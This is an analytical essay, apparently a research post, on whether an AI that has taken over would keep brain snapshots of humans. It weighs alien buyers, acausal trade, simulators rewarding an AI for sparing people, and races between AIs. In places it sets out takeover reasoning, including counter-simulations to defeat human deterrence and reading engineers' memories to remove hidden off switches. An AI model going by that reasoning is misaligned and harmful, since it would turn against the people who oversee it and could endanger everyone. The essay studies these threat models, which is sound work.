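A commenter under Greenblatt's notes argued that dormant copies would suit the most buyers. The AI has to decide what to do with people before it knows which other civilizations exist or what they want. Some buyers might pay extra for a humanity that had gone on living with a star system of its own. Others might prefer an untouched copy to one that had spent millions of years developing in poor conditions, and others might want humans only as curiosities. From snapshots, the AI could supply nearly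 all of them, and could even rebuild the solar system if a buyer wanted it. It would lose only the few buyers who insisted on the original humanity, continued without a break.

The commenter added that more bidders would mean a higher price. An AI that kept only living humans could deal only with what the commenter called "Very Specific Altruists". With an archive, it could also have "Weird Curious Zookeepers" bidding against them. In an ordinary auction, the winner pays slightly more than the second-highest bidder would. If an altruist would pay a hundred stars and a zookeeper sixty, the zookeeper's bid guarantees the AI about sixty.

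Greenblatt objected that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that humans considered as bad as death. He added that some bidders might pay the AI to avoid doing such things. The commenter answered that aliens could care about so many things that their wishes were unlikely to match what living people want. Advanced minds, in the commenter's view, might respect our choices about as much as we respect the choices of trees, and offer us a pleasant zoo designed partly for other purposes.

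The auction comparison fits living humans better than stored copies. There is only one original Earth, so buyers have to compete for it. The AI can sell copies of an archive to both the altruist and the zookeeper, so neither has to outbid the other. But an altruist who wants to keep stored humans away from buyers who would harm them must pay the AI to refuse every other offer, and would find it very hard to check that the AI had kept no spare copy.

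### Three decision theories

Some possible customers are too far away to ever exchange a signal with the AI. Whether the AI could gain anything from them depends on how it makes decisions. Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people, chosen because they reason alike, each receive a letter asking them to either cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives themselves $5. They cannot communicate, and each cares only about their own money. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

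A causal decision theorist considers only the effects of a choice. Your letter does not affect anyone else's, so defecting leaves you $5 richer whatever the others do.

An evidential decision theorist judges a choice by what they would expect to happen if they learned they had made it. If you cooperate, that is evidence that people who think like you are cooperating too. Suppose this evidence raises your estimate of the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by *d*. You then expect to get an extra 19 × $2 × *d* from them, which exceeds $5 if *d* is above about 13 percentage points.

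Under functional decision theory, you choose as though you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs. If at least three other players use the same procedure, you cooperate, because their gifts total at least $6. A buyer following this theory would also pay an AI it met too late to influence, if the AI had made its archive because it correctly predicted a generous payment. If the buyer's procedure were one that refused at that point, there would be no archive to buy.

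These differences limit which agents can make deals with each other. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist in such a game, because the causal decision theorist would not cooperate in return. However, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) says that some variants of causal decision theory do take correlated choices into account, so knowing that an AI follows causal decision theory is not enough to predict what it would do.

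### Payment from places the AI can never reach

In acausal trade, each side acts on a prediction of what the other will do. For example, an AI might want paperclips, while a civilization far outside its reach likes humans. The civilization makes some paperclips if it predicts that the AI will look after humans in return, and the AI looks after humans if it predicts that the civilization will make paperclips. Each has to understand the other well enough for its choice to depend on what the other would really do.

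Evidential cooperation in large worlds does not require such detailed prediction. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that the universe is probably so large that many distant agents think about these problems as we do. Promoting their values when you sacrifice little of your own is therefore evidence that they are promoting yours. In his example, someone who cares only about suffering has already removed most of it nearby. They can either reduce it a little more, a gain of 1 by their own values, or build a flourishing society worth 100 to agents elsewhere. Building the society is evidence that someone in the opposite position, surrounded by art and misery, is relieving the misery.

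Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should therefore pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's values. An AI that gave a trillionth of the weight to agents who want evolved species to survive might store its makers for that reason alone. It has reason to help even agents who can do nothing for it, because its choice is also evidence about what agents who can help it will do.

His conditions would exclude many AIs. The AI must care about events it can never observe and be able to work out what its partners want, and those partners must care about events near the AI. An AI that wanted only to protect its own reward signal would gain nothing from paperclips or anything else in another part of the universe.

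In 2023 Christiano argued that these ideas are quite strong when the sacrifice is tiny, and that evidential cooperation seems enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilization. Soares replied that it had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely. He planned to explain why but gave it low priority, which left Christiano's argument mostly unanswered. The field is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work from 2017 to 2025 and says the subject is not currently a research priority for the center.

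Distant civilizations cannot collect the snapshots. A civilization that wants humans to live well gets nothing from a file that nobody runs, so it would have reason to pay for copies that are running or for living people, and perhaps for nothing less. An archive would mainly help an AI that had not yet worked out what those civilizations wanted. Greenblatt thinks the AIs in *AI 2027* could probably have worked this out before they killed anyone. If they could not, snapshots would let them honour the bargain later.

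### Payment from humans who succeeded

Other humans are the most likely to care about us. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and in some of them humanity may have built an AI that shares its values. The humans in those branches could offer to serve a misaligned AI's goals there if that AI spares the humans in its own branch.

How much surviving human civilizations in other branches could offer depends on how common they are. A 20 percent estimate of humanity's chances may only express ignorance about whether it survives in nearly all branches or fails in nearly all of them, so it doesn't imply that humanity survives in 20 percent of them. Suppose survival from here required 75 independent quantum events to go the right way, each with even odds. The survivors would then have 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³, of the total weight of the branches.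 Even if they gave away everything in a reachable universe of 3 × 10⁵¹ kilograms, the AIs in the failed branches would each receive the equivalent of only about 8 × 10²⁸ kilograms, a twenty-fifth of the Sun's mass.

That is too little to trade for a star system but far more than an archive needs. If the survivors gave only a millionth of their resources, the total would still equal about the mass of the Moon. They would not know whether each failed branch's AI wanted paperclips, gold obelisks or something else. If they divided the total evenly among a trillion possible goals, each AI would still receive around 80 million tonnes of what it liked. This is much more than the 20 tonnes needed for storage, but much less than the AI would lose from a seven-hour delay. An AI that values every kilogram equally would therefore have no reason to scan anyone.

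The survivors might also have better uses for their resources. At the edge of their territory they could meet AIs that had killed and stored other species, and could buy those snapshots directly, knowing that the seller existed. Supporters of the human bargain compare it to insurance. Before anyone knows which branches will fail, all of them gain by promising that those that succeed will rescue the rest. But insurers charge more for visible risks, and more careful civilizations might not offer the same terms to one that was plainly careless with AI.

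### Preservation as a signal

According to an argument published in 2026, the AI would have a reason to preserve its makers even if nobody wants to buy them. When it meets other AIs, neither side will know whether the other is stronger, what it wants or which norms it enforces. An AI that wiped out its creators may look like a ruthless maximizer, and the others might exclude it from alliances or attack it first. An AI that had kept its creators alive and flourishing could point to them as evidence of restraint towards the weak. Some of the other AIs might also be loyal to their own makers and inclined to punish AIs that were not loyal to theirs.

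Whether an AI spares humans may also depend on its decision theory. An AI using causal decision theory would spare them only if it expected someone to find out. One using evidential decision theory might take its own restraint as a sign that it would do well among other civilizations, or it might take ruthlessness as a better sign of that. One using functional decision theory could reason that similar AIs elsewhere were making the same choice, and that it would prefer to live among AIs that show restraint.

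The argument is about living humans and is much weaker for a silent archive. A signal distinguishes trustworthy AIs from ruthless ones only if sending it takes more resources than the ruthless ones are willing to use. Storing 130 kilograms of data is trivial for both. If 99 percent of trustworthy AIs and 98 percent of ruthless ones kept an archive, an observer who started at 50 percent would put the chance that an AI is trustworthy at 50.3 percent after finding an archive and 33 percent after finding none. The AI might therefore keep one mainly to avoid looking less trustworthy than its peers.

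An archive could even count against its owner. Many of the snapshots in *AI 2027* would include memories of the attack that killed the people in them. An AI could edit those memories or scan people before the attack, but an observer who knew this would trust the archive less. Living humans are harder to fake, though the same 2026 argument includes the caveat that an AI might force its captives to look happy, or kill them and fabricate the evidence.

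Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs may not need such signals, because they could inspect each other's minds. They could also redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. If an alien AI could see directly that ours keeps its agreements, it would not need to know how ours had treated humans. One reply is that an AI that opens its mind to a stranger exposes its weaknesses, and that a more advanced AI might display a false mind that passed inspection. An AI could offer its preserved creators as evidence without exposing itself in this way.

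If outsiders could inspect the AI's memory, buyers could confirm that the snapshots came from real brains, and altruists could confirm that no other copies remained. This would make the archive easier to sell, giving the AI more reason to keep it for buyers who want humans. Inspection would also make the archive less useful as a signal, so the AI would have almost no reason to keep it for the sake of its reputation.

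## Whether possible simulators would reward keeping the copies

The buyers considered so far would all pay for what the AI does with real people. But the AI and the humans could all be in a simulation, and whoever runs it could be watching what the AI does with its power. An AI that could not rule this out might treat humans well as a precaution. It is less clear that the AI would store copies of them for this reason, because the most detailed proposal of this kind offers no reward for copies that are never run.

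### Nelson's promise and Matolcsi's planets

Rolf Nelson suggested exploiting this doubt in 2007, on the SL4 mailing list. He promised publicly that if humanity ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead. Each would be in a simulated world it could not tell from the real one, and he would switch off any that set out to destroy humanity. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones. Nelson thought this had a low but non-zero chance of working. Turchin points out that the rogue AI might not believe anyone would build a friendly AI, or that Nelson would have access to it.

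Nelson also made an open-ended version of the promise. Because a friendly AI would be smarter than he was, he would ask it afterwards which promise would have worked best, and keep that promise if it took no more than about 0.001 percent of humanity's resources. That promise could include a reward for keeping archives.

Nick Bostrom discussed the idea briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it anthropic capture. Anthropic reasoning is working out what to believe about the world given that you are one of the observers in it. If most AIs that seem to have just taken over a planet are in simulations, an AI in that position should suspect that it is in one too.

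David Matolcsi proposed a detailed scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A humanity that has solved alignment and settled much of the universe simulates many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of them, the simulators want it to stop anyone from building a rival AI, leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, and rewrite its own code so that it can never go back on this. If it does all this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

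A real AI that complied would give up one planet and could still take the rest of the universe. Despite the post's title, Matolcsi says the plan contains no trick, since humans in successful worlds would really hand over resources in exchange for the lives of humans in the others.

### How likely the simulation has to be

Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in such a simulation, R the reward for complying, and *c* what it loses by complying if its world is real. It should comply if:

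**pR > (1 − p)c**

This is the same as p > c/(R + c). With 10 planets against 1, *p* must exceed 1/11, or about 9 percent.

If the simulators gave the AI the same 10 planets for keeping an archive, the threshold would fall almost to zero. Keeping existing snapshots takes about 20 tonnes of matter, and 10 planets like the Earth have a mass of 6 × 10²⁵ kilograms, so the AI should keep the snapshots if *p* is above about 3 in 10²².

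Delaying seven hours to make snapshots of living people would lose the AI about 250 million stars if its world is real. A reward of 10 planets would not make up for that unless the AI were almost certain that it was in a simulation. Matolcsi therefore proposes that the simulators find out how much each AI expects to lose through delay and reward it with well over that amount. He thinks enough people alive today care about their families' survival for humanity to set aside about one part in ten million of its resources for these rewards.

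The number of simulations might seem to matter as much as the payment, but for an AI that simply wants resources it drops out. Suppose a fraction *q* of civilizations like ours solve alignment, and each of these runs N simulations. For every *q* × N simulated takeovers there are 1 − *q* real ones, so the condition becomes:

**q × N × R > (1 − q) × c**

N × R is the total reward that each successful civilization has available to give. A million simulations that each give the AI 10 planets are worth the same to it as one that gives it 10 million. In the comments, Soares and Habryka both said that running many simulations adds nothing to an ordinary acausal trade. Matolcsi agreed that this was true for an ideal reasoner, but he wanted the simulations to influence AIs that reason less abstractly and might be moved by the number of copies in their position.

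If each successful civilization spends one ten-millionth of its resources on payments, and the simulators accept what the AI offers, *q* must be at least the value in the table.

| What the AI does | Share of its resources it loses if its world is real | Lowest *q* at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Waits a year to keep the Earth livable, with aliens 100 million light years away | 1 part in 100 million | 1 in 11 |
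| Waits a year, with no aliens nearby | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 in 500 |
| Scans everyone, with a seven-hour delay | 1 part in 6 trillion | 1 in 600,000 |
| Keeps snapshots it already has | 7 parts in 10⁴⁸ | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

### No price for dormant copies

The last two rows depend on simulators rewarding an archive. Matolcsi's proposed rewards give little reason to expect that, because he names none for copies that stay in storage. He would give the AI 10 planets for leaving humans alone, with a deduction in proportion to the number killed, and up to 10 more for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants did not object to. He would still give 2 planets if some humans remained permanently alive and free. He would also give 2 if the AI killed everyone but ran them as uploads, provided his superintelligent advisers assured him that the uploads had experiences like those of living people.

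The omission follows from his motive. He says he makes the offer because part of him doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and a file that nobody runs does not satisfy that wish. The simulators would not need the file either, because they already have a complete record of each person they are simulating. An archive made inside the simulation rescues nobody, so they could want one only as evidence of what real AIs would do.

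Suppose the simulators nonetheless gave the AI a tenth of a planet for keeping an archive, because someone might revive the people later. Suppose also that sparing humanity uses one planet and running everyone as uploads uses a thousandth of one. If we ignore delay, the AI's best choice depends on *p*.

| Probability of being in the simulation | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|
| Below 3 in 10²⁰ | Delete the snapshots |
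| From there to about 1 in 1,900 | Store them without running them |
| From 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 9 | Run them |
| Above 1 in 9 | Spare living people |

If *p* is above 1 in 11, the AI does better by sparing people than by killing and deleting them, but running uploads is better still until *p* reaches 1 in 9. Storing an archive is the best choice only for an AI that thinks the simulation very unlikely but still guards against it. If the simulators don't reward archives, storing one is never the best choice.

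Taking delay into account further strengthens the case for sparing people. If scanning people takes about as long as sheltering them, as Greenblatt thinks, an AI willing to scan them for a reward from the simulators could instead spare them with little extra delay and receive five times as much.

An AI might hope to store people now and decide what to do with them once it knows whether it is in a simulation. Keeping options open makes an archive attractive for other purposes, but Matolcsi's conditions are designed to remove this advantage by requiring the AI to commit itself before it knows. An AI that kills everyone, keeps the files and postpones the decision has already violated those conditions.

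Scanning could even look like an attempt to expose the simulation. To avoid creating people who suffer, Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be actors from outside the simulation, or beings that behave like people but have no experiences. If an AI recorded every connection in eight billion brains, the simulators would have to supply eight billion convincing brains, which might mean simulating real minds. Simulators who shared his concern might stop the simulation before the scanning began, and would have some reason to favour AIs that left people's brains alone.

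An archive makes more sense for people who die before the AI can comply. Matolcsi expects that an AI in a hurry to take over might use weapons of mass destruction despite the deduction. If it killed 2 billion of 8 billion people, it would lose 2.5 planets. If it had preserved their brains and later ran them all, it would get half a planet back, assuming the reward for uploads scaled with their number. It would earn that reward by running them, so the archive would only be an intermediate step. Habryka imagined an AI doing something similar with the whole population, making some quick brain scans and reviving humanity a few years later. Because of the delay, he thought it would be surprising if the AI left the people now living alive.

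### Whether enough civilizations succeed

Matolcsi was answering an essay in which Soares had criticised simpler versions of the idea. Soares argued that an AI that wants paperclips cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips, however sophisticated its decision theory. He argued that humans could not fool it with simulations run on today's computers, or persuade it to give them half the universe by promising a reward out of that half. If they gave back 1 percent of the universe, the AI would end up with 51 percent when it could have had everything. Under Matolcsi's plan, humans would ask for far less, and the reward would come from worlds where the AI never took over.

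Soares, who gave the example of survival depending on 75 quantum events, then questioned whether there are enough such worlds. He guesses that if humanity is going to fail, fewer than one in 2⁷⁵ of the branches that start from the present will succeed. That fraction is enough to make storing the copies worthwhile for the AI, but not scanning people.

Matolcsi saw no reason to count only branches that start from the present. Any civilization similar enough to think of the same plan would also count, including one that branched off from ours 200 years ago. Soares answered that the further back the branches start, the more survivors there are, but the more doomed civilizations those survivors have to rescue, and the less they care about ours in particular.

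Greenblatt and Matolcsi also argued that the one in 2⁷⁵ figure was inconsistent with Soares's own career. Tiny chance events determined which child his parents had. If takeover risk would be even one in 10 billion higher without him, those events changed the odds of survival by that much, which is vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. If his work on AI safety made less difference than that, he would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria. Soares agreed that chance events 50 years ago could have made a large difference, since different people would have been born. But he still guessed that saving a doomed Earth over a few years would take more than 75 lucky events.

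The argument about his career seems sound, but it doesn't make the plan work for living people. Greenblatt remarked that survival in one branch in 10 billion would be "rough from a trade perspective". At that rate, a successful civilization spending a ten-millionth of its resources could not compensate an AI for a seven-hour delay, let alone a year-long one.

Soares also objected that simulators have to guess which AIs really arise. He expected most of their guesses to be AIs that no real civilization ever builds, so hardly any of the reward would be meant for real ones. He withdrew the objection after a private debate with Matolcsi, accepting that a real AI would be just as unsure which kind it was. He also accepted that simulators could avoid guessing by waiting until a species in their own territory was about to build a misaligned AI, then secretly testing that one. A commenter, dxu, still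 thought that a good enough reasoner could tell simulation from reality. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence would be hard, but thought this no longer mattered much.

His reason best connects simulators with stored copies. Simulators who have found a real AI don't need to hide from it. They could introduce themselves, buy its makers for one star and give the makers another, instead of secretly watching the AI and giving it two stars if it gave its makers one. The result would be the same, provided that AIs expect such offers and save copies of their makers. Dormant copies would then be enough, but the AI would be keeping them to sell, and that sale is no more certain than any other sale to aliens. Matolcsi replied that simulations would still protect people in worlds where the AI had searched and found no friendly aliens within reach.

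### Simulations run by the AI itself

Lucius Bushnaq objected in the comments on Matolcsi's post that "two can play this game". An AI that has wiped out humanity can also simulate young AIs, and in its simulations nobody rewards them for sparing people. If humans win with a small probability *q* and then run *s* simulations, the AI needs to run about *s* × *q*/*e* of its own to lower the probability a young AI assigns to being in a human-run simulation to *e*. If *q* and *e* are both one in a thousand and humans would run a million simulations, the AI also needs only a million. The AI is much more likely to win, so it can easily run that many.

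These counter-simulations would not by themselves change a young AI's decision, because neither choice gains it anything inside one. Suppose the AI gives a 10 percent chance to being in a human-run simulation and 90 percent to being in reality. Complying gains it 0.1 × 10 = 1 planet on average and loses it 0.9. If there are then so many counter-simulations that the AI gives them a 99 percent chance, the human-run simulation falls to 0.1 percent and reality to 0.9 percent. Complying now gains 0.01 of a planet and loses 0.009, so the AI still complies. To change the decision, the victorious AI would have to reward its simulated copies for killing people. Matolcsi doubted that an AI that counted every planet would offer more than humans who would give many planets to save one.

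Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would ever happen. He compared the situation to a fight between Alice and Bob over a pie, which Alice is almost sure to win. If they settle, Bob's share is about as small as his chance of winning, and simulations don't enlarge it. Bushnaq did not know whether humanity's share would keep it alive for an hour or a billion years. Greenblatt thought that a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed. He guessed that about half of all resources end up with evolved species, many of which would give up some of their share to save others.

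Counter-simulations would matter much more to an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, because such an AI wants to know which world it is in, not how many planets it can influence. Matolcsi thinks humans could demand more from it. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an AI aligned with humanity, give it a 50 percent chance if it merely spared people, and at most 25 percent if it harmed them unnecessarily. Storing copies of humans would not improve those odds. He concedes that the AI might instead conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let every simulated version succeed, an escape Nelson had listed in 2007.

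Soares describes offers of this kind as threats, meaning harm that someone would inflict, to their own detriment, only to change the AI's behaviour. He expects a well-designed AI to ignore threats, since giving in would invite more of them. Matolcsi answered that his main offer leaves the AI better off than if nobody had simulated it. That seems right for the offer of 10 planets, but it is harder to defend for the survival lottery, in which the simulators lower the AI's chances because it refused.

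### Promises that nobody can enforce

The plan also depends on what people will want after they have survived. Matolcsi worries that in a million years, with his friends safe, he will no longer feel like giving up 10 planets, so he wants to commit himself now. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, replied that nothing people do today can bind them after their wants change in this way, just as an adult will ignore a childhood vow to spend all their future money on comic books and action figures.

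Matolcsi thought that an adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of their wealth on action figures. Wei Dai was not convinced, because money brings people diminishing returns, while people who valued every additional galaxy equally would feel the loss of a hundred-millionth much more. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) adds that people might keep a vague promise in the most convenient way, without achieving anything. It also says that a friendly AI might run the simulations unprompted, which would make a promise unnecessary.

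Turchin answered Wei Dai that a young AI would not know whether humans would keep their word either, so it would put the chance at one half and still accept. Successful civilizations would then have to set aside about twice as much for the reward. The doubling could matter for a year's delay, where the margin may be thin, but would hardly matter for 20 tonnes of storage.

### Simulators with other wishes

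Soares saw no particular reason for simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for achieving its own goals well, or for filling its world with something they liked. Matolcsi replied that the descendants of Earth have the most obvious reason to simulate this moment on Earth, and that descendants who share human values have at least as much reason as misaligned AIs. But he accepted that if the AI thought of many equally likely simulators, it might give up guessing and do what it already wanted to do.

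Whether the AI should keep an archive depends more on the balance between these simulators than on their total probability. If some would reward it with 10 planets for keeping the archive and others with 10 planets for deleting it, the AI should keep the archive when the probability of the first group exceeds that of the second by more than about 3 in 10²². Storage takes so little material that almost any difference between the AI's estimates of these probabilities would decide the matter. Simulators who dislike waste, or who regard captive copies of people as a moral horror, would add to the case for deletion.

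Some simulators might also refuse to reward certain AIs. Matolcsi would not give 10 planets to an AI that planned atrocities on them, though he would try to find a substitute it liked. In his example, an AI that cares most about fox-hunting gets 30 planets but may hunt only robot foxes that feel nothing. An AI whose goals allowed no such compromise would expect no reward from him, so it would have no reason to hold back.

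Matolcsi expects the AI to become steadily surer that its world is real as it grows, because few simulators would bother to compute whole galaxies. By then it would have rewritten its own code in a way that keeps living humans safe, but this would not protect an archive that the AI kept only as a hedge against being in a simulation. Turchin argues that the doubt never disappears entirely, since simulators may themselves be in a simulation and the AI cannot know how many levels lie above it. The remaining doubt might be enough reason to keep an archive that weighs only 20 tonnes.

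### An AI that ignores the argument

An AI could also find all this unpersuasive. Matolcsi imagines one that won't give up a planet it can see for a reward from beings it has never met. He guesses that such an AI would not manage to take over the world, but admits that many shrewd politicians would react the same way. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* argues that people never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that whatever explains this may apply to most other powerful minds.

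In 2007 Nelson also considered two ways an AI might come to assume that it isn't in a simulation. Its makers might program it to assume this because they were sure their own world was real. Or it might evolve through a process that favored minds that ignored the possibility of being simulated. Either seems plausible for an AI whose training rewarded it for getting things done.

Nelson's list also included an AI that destroys the world before it considers whether the world is a simulation. He added that this could still be a partial success if the AI later changed its mind and recreated a world for humans to live in. To bring back the same people, it would need snapshots that it had made for some other reason, before it thought of the simulators. Even then, Matolcsi's simulators would have stepped in when the killing began, and only more forgiving ones would reward an AI that complied so late.

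## Why the AI might delete the copies anyway

An AI could find every motive covered so far unconvincing. If it expected no buyers, had nothing left to learn from humans, did not worry about simulators and did not care about people, it would consider even 20 tonnes of storage a waste.

### The argument from indifference

The case for deletion rests on four premises:

1. The AI gives humans no weight as an end.
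2. It expects copies of them to bring it nothing else it wants.
3. Keeping the copies uses some resources.
4. The AI takes every gain open to it, however small.

If all four are true, the AI does not keep the copies. The benefit B in the rule B > C + S + R is then zero, so any positive total for C + S + R is enough for the AI to delete them.

*But why would the AI kill us?* responds to the common objection that the AI could find far more matter and energy elsewhere. Soares argues that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose, because it "can just harvest both". It would take any resource that yields more than it takes to collect, even if the yield is small. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living things on a square metre releases about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, and his AI would kill them for that energy. By the same reasoning,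 an AI could turn an asteroid into new memory and still reuse the archive's 130 kilograms, writing new data over the snapshots without erasing them first.

The argument is valid, so anyone who expects an archive has to reject a premise. Christiano and Greenblatt reject the first because they think the AI may care slightly about people. A commenter under Soares's post rejected the second, pointing out that an AI with no liking for humans could still value them for trade or science, or worry about how other powerful beings would respond. Soares said several times in the comments that he was only describing what an indifferent AI would do, and that showing AIs will be indifferent takes a further argument.

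Economics offers another way to reject the second premise, but only for living people. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives human welfare zero weight but wants what people produce. If the AI is patient, it takes only part of their output, because people with nothing left produce less next year. In the model, the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor flee to a rival AI.

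A stored person produces nothing, so this incentive disappears. Running the copies as workers would not restore the incentive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that running one emulated person would take at least 10,000 advanced AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Better hardware would lower that cost, but it would also make the AI's own labour cheaper.

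### Why the AI would pick humans

An archive of humans would take up very little room, but so would countless other things the AI could keep, just as Arnault could spend $77 on many different things in Yudkowsky's example. To keep the archive, the AI would need a reason that doesn't apply equally to everything else of the same size.

People are irreplaceable, but that alone is not enough reason for an AI to keep copies of them. A cubic metre of seawater is irreplaceable too, since its roughly 3 × 10²⁸ molecules are in an arrangement that will never recur, yet nobody expects an AI to store a record of it. At 100 bits per molecule, that record would fill about 50,000 times as much memory as snapshots of everyone alive.

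Still, an AI could have a reason to keep the copies that isn't specifically about humans. The memory bank in *AI 2027* holds the genomes of all animals and plants, with brain scans where appropriate. An AI that liked complicated things with a long history would store brains and ignore seawater. It would also have enough material, since a mass equal to the Earth's could make about 5 × 10²² archives of 130 kilograms each.

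Competition for space is therefore a serious problem only if the AI has so little memory that copies of humans would have to matter more to it than its own research data, or if its interests are so broad that the whole reachable universe could not hold everything that qualifies. Otherwise, the objection shows only that taking up little space is no reason to keep something. Defenders of an archive mostly accept this, but argue that a weak reason is enough for keeping something so small.

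### AIs in a race

Christiano thought that conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He explained under Soares's post that AIs as a group lose almost nothing from a delay of a few days, but an AI that falls a few days behind its rival may end up with a much smaller share.

Suppose that two AIs start level, that their industries grow at the same rate, and that they eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their industry. If one of them stops to scan people and the other does not, its share falls below 50 percent by these amounts:

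| Length of the pause | If industry doubles every year | If industry doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0.01 percentage points | 0.17 percentage points |
| 1 day | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 30 days | 1.4 | 17 |

With monthly doubling, an AI with a rival loses about ten billion times as much by waiting a day as an AI without one. Greenblatt considers an AI's motivation to keep humans alive large if it is willing to give up a thousandth of all resources to do so. But an AI with a rival would lose more than three thousandths of its own share by pausing for seven hours.

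The seven-hour estimate also assumes that the scanners already exist. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the first human scan would take two to four months even with superintelligent help, because preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines are available. Months of tests on mice would have to come first. According to the same analysis, a superintelligence probably couldn't find a fundamentally better method. An AI at war could preserve brains and scan them afterwards, but preserving them would still take robots away from the fighting.

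The AIs might avoid the race by making a deal, as the two AIs in *AI 2027* do when they agree on a common successor. If both sides paused for the same seven hours, neither would fall behind. Turchin urges AIs to merge in this way, each with influence in proportion to its resources, but he expects most of his message to fail with AIs already at war. A deal also saves people only if one of the parties asks for them to be saved. A commenter under Soares's post warned that AIs could divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

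Soares thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, so he does not expect a long contest. The winner would then have time to scan people, unless it had already killed them to win.

### People who die before anyone scans them

An AI may kill people while taking over, and commenters under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disagreed about how many deaths to expect. Greenblatt had been somewhat persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of the population. One commenter replied that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule, and that an AI doesn't need them. Another thought killing nearly everyone was usually the better plan because it removes an intelligent adversary.

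Greenblatt replied that mass killing provokes a stronger response, while a patient AI can build power gradually. He added that an AI might gain little by killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent. A third commenter feared that an AI would start a nuclear war as the quickest route to power, especially if it had to act before a rival. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. That could still be well over a billion people, and most of their brains would burn or decay while the AI had few robots left to collect them. Other AIs might also try to take over and fail, killing people whom nobody had planned to record.

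Even the well-prepared AI in *AI 2027* would have trouble saving everyone's brain. Its factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If output then doubled every year, the factories would have made about 32 million more robots by the middle of 2030, when the killing begins. If we again assume that a brain stays usable for a day and a robot needs an hour to preserve it, those robots could save about 770 million brains, less than a tenth of humanity.

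But in the scenario, the weapons silently infect almost everyone and become lethal only when a chemical is sprayed, so the AI could save nearly everyone by spraying one city at a time, as robots became free. The same 32 million robots could process 8 billion people in about 11 days. People in the remaining cities would realise what was happening, but by then the AI could easily overpower them. Deaths during the takeover are therefore a strong reason to expect an incomplete archive from a weak AI that has to strike early, but they matter much less for an AI that has already won and can choose when to act.

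### Priorities too small to act on

An AI might want to store copies of people but never do it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do well at extremely small priorities that take few resources and have nothing to do with the rest of their work. For example, many people would give a dollar to save a rare beetle, but few have ever looked up how, because finding out would take more effort than the dollar is worth to them.

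Greenblatt considers this failure plausible but unlikely in an AI, because an AI running a huge industrial expansion may be better at handling small side projects. A superintelligence could presumably give a minor question more thought than a whole human institution could, without slowing its main work.

The comparison with human organisations is more convincing for scanning than for storage. Storing finished snapshots takes one instruction and a little upkeep. Scanning living people is a large engineering project, even if it uses only a tiny share of the AI's resources. Because scanning destroys the brain, the AI cannot try again if it later finds that it recorded the wrong molecules. It would need to test the process on animals and have the machines ready before it killed anyone. An AI that gave humans a trillionth of its attention might not start this work in time.

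Deleting the copies can also be a tiny priority. If an AI is too busy to save people it slightly likes, it may also be too busy to reclaim 130 kilograms of memory it doesn't urgently need. Such an AI wouldn't scan living people but might keep existing snapshots, contrary to the fourth premise.

### The archive as a liability

The second reason Soares gives for an AI to kill people is that humans who have built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks it would be easier to take them apart than to watch all of them forever. A commenter under his post replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, using few resources compared with what a human body needs to stay alive. A dormant snapshot needs no police because it cannot build or plan anything, so the danger comes from whoever gets hold of it.

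The AI might delete the copies of its developers so that a thief could not run and question them. Turchin tells his AI readers that humans may hide off switches in their systems and never discuss some of them publicly. If he is right, a few engineers would remember how to shut the AI down, and a rival that stole their copies could interrogate thousands of instances of them at once. The AI could protect itself by reading those memories first and removing the switches. It could also delete only the few thousand people who knew the most about it and keep the other 8 billion.

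Encryption would protect the rest. If the AI encrypted the archive with a key a few dozen bytes long and stored the key elsewhere, a thief who took only the data couldn't use it. But destroying every copy of the key would then in effect delete everyone in the archive.

Restored humans could cause trouble only if the AI ran them with access to something important. The AI could study them in a closed simulation or leave them dormant, so it has far more control over this risk than over theft.

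An AI that cared about the people in its archive might delete them to keep rivals from using them in threats. A rival that stole a copy could threaten to torture the people in it unless the AI surrendered some territory, though this wouldn't work on an AI that was indifferent to them. Greenblatt mentions threats as one reason an AI might harm humans, and thinks the results would probably be worse than death. If AIs ignore threats, as Soares expects, rivals have little reason to make them. An AI that was less sure it would ignore threats could refuse to sell any copies, but it would lose whatever buyers might have paid.

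### Whether the remote chances cancel out

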